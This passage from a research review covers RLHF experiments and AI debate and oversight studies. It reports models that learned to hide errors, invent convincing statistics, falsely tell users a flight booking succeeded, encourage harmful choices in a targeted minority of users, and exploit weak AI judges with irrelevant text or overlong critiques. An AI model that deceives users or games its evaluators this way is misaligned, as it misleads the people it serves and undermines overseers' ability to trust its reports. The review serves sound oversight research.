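Correctness barely changed. The last two columns are close to d, the chance in the contest model that a judge spots a falsehood. With Arena votes as the reward, d dropped almost to 0.29, the threshold that a true answer needs when p is 0.7. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used all their time on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before.

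The models had become better at hiding errors. When the story model was wrong, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tried. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58%, but evaluators could easily see that only the untrained model's program was wrong. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting a judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

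However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500, so the model couldn't have known the answer to about 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it couldn't reward answers for being correct, and the model being trained could improve only by sounding better.

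Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena version with the full stories, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. The programming task had a milder form of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

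We therefore can't infer from the original experiment how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But the evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, and the flaw helps explain why. Optimizing for approval produced more right answers when the model and reward model could both read the story, and better arguments for wrong answers when they couldn't. Users ask both kinds of question. A chatbot can reread a document the user has pasted in, but neither it nor the reward model can look up which of two job offers will make someone happier.

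### Users as judges

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a user wants to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned the same kinds of behavior.

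The researchers accept that few real people would reward such a therapist, so they repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users giving this kind of feedback. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The other 98% of users offered so little protection because the training formula applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, good ratings from other kinds of users don't cancel the bad ones. This also makes the harm hard to find. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original.

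In other cases the harm spreads beyond a minority of users. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, simulated 20,000 conversations between an assistant and a mix of users, then trained the assistant on those conversations. When 10% of the users were biased, the assistant became less honest on general tests. Perhaps the harm stays within a minority when the model can recognize those users and spreads when it can't, but nobody has compared the two cases directly.

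Nearly all the models trained in these experiments are far smaller than today's leading chatbots. Larger models have learned more facts, so there are fewer questions on which their answers are uncertain and can shift toward the user's view. But they may also be better at predicting what a particular user wants to hear and at fabricating evidence that passes a quick check.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to subtract points for bad behavior. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. If agreeing answers all earn 0.2 more reward than corrections, the penalty is 0.2. In the example with the one overrated answer, it is about 0.44 when β = 0.1. They haven't tested this penalty, and it leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place. It also requires a program that can reliably detect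 agreement with false beliefs, which is difficult when a model agrees by leaving out the reasons against them.

In the courtroom game, Wei and colleagues first tried gentler methods. They described the forbidden tactics in the instructions and trained the prosecutor on examples of arguments that avoided them. Both helped at first, but the effect wore off as training for persuasion continued. The models correctly identified the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning but still used them in their arguments. A model trained to recognize invented facts learned to do so almost perfectly, but this hardly changed how often it used bad tactics.

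Penalties worked better. Combined with the instructions, they cut the number of bad tactics per game by more than half, and by 72% for the smaller model when it had also trained on clean arguments from GPT-5.4 mini. Persuasiveness still improved, but by about 30% instead of roughly 75%. Pressure tactics declined more than distortion did. The same Qwen model assigned the penalties and measured the drop in bad tactics, so part of that drop may be tactics it failed to detect.

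Williams and colleagues had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding general safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve the model's scores on standard tests.

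When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of looking correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. Rewarding correctness requires an answer key, which developers have for programming problems and school exams but not for most of what people ask.

Hindsight feedback is an attempt to improve the judge without an answer key, by collecting ratings after the user has seen the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had an AI simulate them. Their chatbots advised simulated customers who were choosing among three products. The chatbot could see every product's features and the customer couldn't. The researchers scored each purchase by its real benefit:

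- −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed
- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- up to 1 if the product was suitable, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one

When a shopping chatbot was trained on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose while the real benefit to them fell below zero. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said that two of the three models had it, when none did. When customers saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out before giving their ratings, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot told the same customer that no model had 8K. It also became more truthful on general tests, although its training had covered only shopping. In a further study with real participants, the chatbot trained this way gave people better outcomes and left them more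 satisfied, so honesty didn't reduce the provider's approval in this case.

The method works because the chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome by raising the customer's hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong. A wrong simulation can still teach the chatbot a wrong answer, though. Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate correctly, but if the simulator predicted that antibiotics cure colds, the simulated patient would recover quickly and give a high rating to the bad advice to take them.

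## Experiments in which two AIs argue before a judge

In most of the training experiments, the judge heard only one side. Debate adds a second AI to point out the first one's errors, and it wins if the judge rejects the first one's answer. Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do, but it also tests whether an opponent can make judges more likely to approve true answers.

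### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game.

1. Two AIs see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
4. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let a false statement pass.

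"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where a user should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare every possible destination.

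Debate can let a judge settle a question that is too large to check directly. Suppose an AI says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, which is too many for the judge to count. The AI must also say how many are in the lower half (41,538), which leaves 36,960 for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The AI then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 splits, the two AIs disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that.

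Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they need. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, while a judge of a long debate between perfect players can supervise everything in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real AIs aren't perfect players and people aren't algorithms.

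The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each AI does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

The claim can fail unless the judge has some evidence the debaters can't fake. For example, two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. In the paper's small experiment, two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. They could not fake the pixels. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

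Debate can also fail if the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes how a dishonest debater could exploit this with an obfuscated argument, in which the opponent can only guess where the flaw is. If one step in 100 is false and the judge has time to check only one, the opponent will guess correctly 1% of the time.

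Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline. The researchers assign the AI one of two answers, the wrong one half the time. The judge questions the AI for a few rounds and then picks an answer. Michael and colleagues also assigned sides in their debates, whereas Irving's debaters choose their own answers. The researchers also dropped Irving's rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses, partly because a judge can't always tell whether someone has lied.

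*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

### The first strong result

Early experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long text, then showed both arguments to judges who hadn't read all of it. The arguments didn't help the judges, and neither did adding a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Michael and colleagues then found that debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when the debaters were GPT-4.

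In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got the first strong result with AI debaters. They used hard questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't.

1. Each of two copies of a model argues for one of two answers. They write their arguments at the same time, in three rounds of up to 150 words each.
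2. Either can quote the story. A program checks each quotation against the text and marks it as verified or unverified.
3. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

The consultant had 300 words per round so that judges read the same amount in both setups. Unaided judges saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
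| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the story get at least 89% of such questions right, so debate brought human judges almost to that level. The researchers had selected these 21 trained judges from 30 for agreeing with the others and explaining their decisions well, so casual readers might do worse.

### The same target, opposite results

Khan and colleagues also made their debaters and consultants more persuasive. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model, which couldn't read the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Neither model had the answer key, so they selected arguments purely by approval. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

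Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. Say a judge accepts a consultant's answer with probability c when it is right and w when it is wrong. As the consultant is right half the time,

approval = (c + w)/2

accuracy = (c + 1 − w)/2

If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 62% and the judge's accuracy is 78%. If selection raises those acceptance rates to 92% and 50%, approval rises to 71%, but accuracy falls to 71%. If the consultant always won, the judge would be right 50% of the time. A consultant that is already convincing when right can gain approval mainly by becoming more convincing when wrong, as Khan and colleagues found.

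When two copies of the same model debate, one wins and the other loses, however persuasive the model is. Better arguments can therefore raise or lower the judge's accuracy, depending on which side they help more. In a tournament among 20 versions of four models, the debater with the right answer had an advantage, which was larger for more persuasive debaters. The structure of the competition therefore determined whether selection for persuasiveness favored the truth. El and Zou's rival sales pitches lacked this structure, because neither side could criticize the other's pitch.

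The human judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In consultancy, judges most often went wrong because they failed to draw out the key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. An opponent would have supplied those quotations. In debate, judges usually went wrong because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. A more skilled debater would make that mistake less often.

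The setup favored the truth, however. Judges could trust the verified quotations, so debaters could hide facts but not forge them, like the sources in Milgrom and Roberts's model. Model judges were less accurate when they saw only arguments, and most accurate when they saw only quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

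Earlier training had also made the debaters inclined to be honest, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this by choosing the most plausible wrong answers. Part of the truth's remaining advantage may come from these models being bad at lying, and a model with more practice might be better at it. The evidence linking persuasiveness to accuracy comes from model judges, since the main human test used debaters of only one strength.

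### When the judge has the same information

When the judge can't see the text, debate helps partly because the debaters can pass on facts that the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the facts but is less able than the debaters to reason about them. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, which covered subjects including mathematics, logic, science and images. The judges were AI models, mostly weaker than the debaters.

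Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Beating a judge who answers the question alone is harder. Debate did so when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, but a judge who could read the article did better still. On the other tasks, debate gave little or no advantage over a judge answering alone. More persuasive debaters again made judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models judge debates poorly because their training mostly teaches them to answer questions directly.

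Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps weak judges. In their debates, one AI solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A critic then says whether the solution is right, and is free to agree. The judge sees the problem and the solution throughout. In the comparison setup, the first AI defends its own solution without a critic, so neither setup forces an AI to argue for something it has rejected.

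They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly. They also read transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
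|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's opinion. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. Five pairings is also a small sample, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

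Judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters because accepting a wrong answer in training rewards the model for giving it. But judges who heard a useful critic ended up only about as accurate as the critic. The critics erred mostly by failing to object, so if both AIs miss an error, the judge probably will too.

Judges seem to benefit less from the back-and-forth of debate than from hearing an independent second opinion. Elasky and colleagues found that judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time as judges who saw the rebuttals too. Extra rounds didn't help Khan and colleagues' model judges either. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges who heard two separate consultants were almost as accurate as debate judges on easier questions (82.2% against 82.5%)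 and somewhat less accurate on harder ones (62.0% against 65.7%). Criticism may therefore be useful without several rounds of debate, but this may not hold for problems like the prime count, where the opponent has to narrow the dispute step by step.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had opinions, whereas readers of a fictional story have no reason to care which answer is right. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They assessed statements such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources, and judges could ask questions. The experiment included 448 debates and 448 sessions with a consultant.

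| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped people with mainstream views and skeptics about equally. Its advantage over consultancy was large in the mainstream group. Consultancy seemed to help skeptics too, so debate's advantage among them was only 4.7 points, which could be chance. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer did the most damage to people who had started with the right one. About half of them gave it up, and among those with mainstream views about 60% did.

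Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used topics that few people know much about, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and then lost interest. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debater defending the false statement argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist, and its opponent pointed to Concorde as a counterexample.

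The study had 507 participants in five experiments, but the main debate result is based on 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Debate also raised confidence, from 58 to 68. Like the longer explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate.

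These results are weaker than they look. The debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group, and with so few people, chance could explain the nine-point difference in their final accuracy. A final accuracy of 57.6% also isn't clearly better than guessing between two statements. The researchers wrote the statements, and no experts checked them.

In debates between a right and a wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is the share that the right answer wins. That share was 88% for human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where they could rely on verified quotations; 70% in Rahman and colleagues', where the debaters cited sources; and 58% in this one, where judges mostly had to take the debaters' word. The experiments differ in many other ways, but this pattern is what we would expect from Irving and colleagues' point about the hidden coin.

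AI judges benefited less consistently. With no planted opinions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, probably too large a drop to be chance. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. After a debate, GPT-4o did about as well as people (69.8%), and it did better when given the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants (up to 78.5%).

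### Panels of judges

Several judges might be harder to fool than one, provided they make different mistakes. If three judges err independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35% of the time, so voting makes judges who are usually wrong even less accurate.

Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

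Panels of AI judges did worse, especially when every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed some copies to start from a true general view of the subject and others from a false one. During discussion, judges in the minority often adopted the majority's position. When the panel had to agree on an answer, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

Wrong views also seemed to spread more easily than right ones in these uniform panels. In panels of three, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 26% of the time and corrected wrong ones 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. Mixing different models reversed the pattern, to 11% and 28% in panels of seven, and discussion then made the panel more accurate.

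This could be a problem for Irving's claim, but the copies may simply have followed their instructions more stubbornly when told to hold a false view than when told to hold a true one. Chance could explain the difference between uniform and mixed panels of three judges, but it is unlikely to explain the difference for panels of seven. Each judge on a mixed panel was also given a different personal background, so it isn't clear that the variety of models caused the difference.

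Khan and colleagues found a similar difference between debate and consultancy. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same AI judge cut its errors by 19% after debates but slightly increased them after consultancies. Adding more copies of the same judge therefore gives a developer little protection from errors that the copies share.

### Arguing against a model's own position

A debater that defends a wrong answer isn't necessarily lying, since it may not know a better one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to test insincerity directly. They asked four models moral and other contested questions several times, in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs, then had the models argue for and against them.

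All four models won more often when they argued for their own position. The researchers take this as support for Irving's claim. But the judge was also an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time no matter which models were debating. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, it would have favored their arguments for their own positions, whatever the quality of those arguments.

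A second result makes this explanation more plausible. When GPT-5 compared single arguments from the same model side by side, it rated the insincere ones higher for clarity, relevance and the amount of evidence they offered. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may take more elaborate reasoning, which reads as higher quality. If the raters who produce training data share this preference, they could reward arguments that contradict the model's own position.

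When debaters took turns, the judge also strongly favored whichever spoke second, probably because the other could not answer its last point. Khan and colleagues avoided this by having both sides write at the same time.

### When the AI chooses its own answer

Assigning sides makes it easy to compare right and wrong answers, but it rules out much of what could go wrong in an ordinary conversation, where a chatbot picks its own answer, often after the user has revealed a preference. When Carro and colleagues let their models choose a side in the 2025 study, the models usually kept their own position if they knew nothing about the judge. If a description suggested that the judge would disagree, they often switched to the judge's side, in both debate and consultancy. An experiment that assigns sides can't detect this kind of sycophancy.

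A chatbot is also usually right much more than half the time, which makes an ordinary conversation less risky than consultancy. The detailed results from Rahman and colleagues give an idea of how much this matters. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. If the consultant were right a share q of the time, and judges reacted to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

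0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

When q is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70% that debate achieved. Someone with a reliable chatbot might therefore do better listening to it alone than weighing two opposing cases, one of which is always wrong.

The effect of selection depends on how much more often right answers win approval than wrong ones. In the same data, judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, so one round of selection would multiply the odds of right answers over wrong ones by about 1.3. After debate, judges accepted right answers 70% of the time and wrong ones 30%, which would multiply the odds by 2.3. Both ratios favor the truth, but gains in persuasiveness, which Khan and colleagues found help wrong consultants most, could much more easily erase the smaller advantage under consultancy.

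Kenton and colleagues measured this more directly by letting the AI choose which answer to argue for. A lone consultant convinced the AI judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so the factor would be 1 and the judge's approval would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the AI argued against an opponent, the judge accepted right choices a little less often and wrong ones much less often.

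The two-answer format also helped judges because, except in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, they knew that one of the two answers was correct, so disproving one showed that the other was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a strange pain sees one explanation and may not know the alternatives. Even if a second chatbot offers a different explanation, both could be wrong. Personal questions may have no correct answer for an opponent to defend.

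The judges also had instructions to find the truth and little reason to want either answer to be true. Debate experiments therefore provide much more evidence about d, the chance that someone spots a falsehood, than about p, the appeal of a pleasing answer to those who miss the falsehood. None tested whether a person who has just quarreled with a friend would choose to read the friend's side.

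## Experiments that train models through debate

An opponent often helps the judge within a single debate. Training runs many thousands of debates and reinforces whatever wins, so both sides can learn the judge's weaknesses as well as the subject. Competition between them favors truthful answers only as long as exposing errors wins more often than exploiting those weaknesses.

### Learning to defend an assigned side

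Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear success in 2024, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B to debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had adjusted to imitate human verdicts. Each debater defended an assigned answer, and its reward was the judge's confidence in that answer.

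Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judges who heard the fully trained debaters were 4 percentage points more accurate. A consultant trained on the same stories also became more convincing, but its judges became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted about 70% fewer, although that drop was barely statistically significant. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to a second judge, GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants'. It seems that the debater learned to argue well, while the consultant learned what worked on one particular judge.

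This experiment can't show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the researchers assigned the sides instead of letting the model choose its answer.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters.) They trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

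They compared three protocols.

1. Solution alone. The solver writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is right.
2. Solution and critique. A critic reads the solution and responds to it before the judge decides.
3. Solution, critique and rebuttal. The solver also gets to answer the critic.

One model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favored the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

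Developers would give users only the solver's first answer. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that a critic may sometimes lie, as long as the solver ends up giving correct answers.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, much as a new model would overtake an older model supervising it.

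### Measuring the judge's reliability

To avoid overrating a judge who accepts everything, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts A right solutions and rejects B, and accepts C wrong solutions and rejects D, the coefficient is

(AD − BC) / √((A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D))

It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness.

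In a made-up example, 70 of 100 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 right solutions and 6 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.69. Later it accepts 68 right ones and 24 wrong ones, and the coefficient drops to 0.29. The solver's approval rate rises from 69% to 92%, while the judge's accuracy falls from 87% to 74%, only 4 percentage points above what it would get by accepting every solution.

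### Accuracy with and without a critic

When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising, but the judge's reliability fell steadily. Accuracy improved at first, then declined. The solver had learned to sway the judge with text unrelated to mathematics. One such habit appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

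With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off near its peak instead of declining.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points (about 45%) that the developer lost by using a judge instead of the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

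The two-point difference is less certain than it looks. The researchers put the chance that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they concede this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison includes four runs with a critic and three without, and only one run used the correct answers.

When training with a critic, the researchers also cut the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player game stable. Only half of each batch trained the solver. These changes alone might delay exploitation of the judge. The three runs without a critic can't rule this out because they differed only in their random seeds.

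Another experiment suggests why exploitation spreads so easily. When the researchers trained the solver on only a fifth of the problems, its mathematical skill carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to convince the judge declined much less. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some of them. If so, a model could learn to manipulate judges in general from a few prompts where manipulation works.

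### Two answers, or an answer and a critic

In a preliminary experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solver learned to exploit a judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw one at a time, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Neither solution could include criticism of the other's errors, and the solver was rewarded for the one the judge preferred. Raters produce most preference data by making the same kind of choice.

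It is less clear whether the critic has to keep learning. Kenton's team found that a critic that didn't train along with the solver was no better than no critic. But in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from improving the critic. It simulated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with a weaker judge. On coding problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but not when the judge also read a critique. Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

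This simulation uses no learning rate, so it gives some independent evidence that criticism itself protects accuracy. But it covered only 28 questions, and choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions is a much weaker form of selection than a long training run. A solver that trains against the same critic for long enough can learn which errors the critic misses. *RLAC* (2025) reports this in an experiment on code. Over three rounds, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that trained with the solver stayed above 39%.

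### Critics that win too often

Competition alone didn't keep the judge reliable. In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracting points for any excess. The critic could still reason privately at greater length. All three limits led to similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Under these limits, a critic that finds a subtle error may not have room to explain it.

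The critic has two advantages over the solver. It sees the solution before it writes, so it can tailor its attack, and it gets the same reward for defeating a correct solution as for defeating a wrong one. In some runs, it was told to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving like critics told to attack. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of the problems.

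Rewards also overrode instructions to answer incorrectly. Solvers told to give wrong answers started out much less accurate than the others but eventually reached about the same peak accuracy. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer, as Irving and colleagues had hoped would be true of debate.

However, a critic that can identify the correct answer may still fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or tended not to change its verdict.

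### Rising accuracy with a misled judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and got a different result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with unfounded objections.

The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because training depends on the gap between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and harsh critiques reduce these rates to 40% and 10%. The gap stays at 30 points, so training favors right solutions as strongly as before. But if 90% of the solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 85% to 45%. If the critic becomes so dominant that the judge accepts only 2% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones, the gap almost disappears, and the solver learns very little about which solutions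 are right. This may be what happened in the runs without word limits.

| | Arnesen and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions about a story the judge can't see | Math problems the model could mostly solve already | Harder math problems |
| Model trained | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Opponent's role | Defends the other answer | Criticizes the solution | Criticizes it in at most 150 words |
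| Result | Judge more accurate | Solver more accurate, judge increasingly misled | Solver more accurate, judge reliable for longer |

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two experiments to the problems used. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of them, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. When nearly every solution is right, a critic can rarely win honestly, and most of its rewards come from discrediting correct solutions. Short reasoning also gives the critic less chance to find the real errors.

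The models, judges and training methods differed too, and nobody has changed them one at a time. The word limit is the best-supported explanation, because Kenton's team saw the critic take over when there was no limit.

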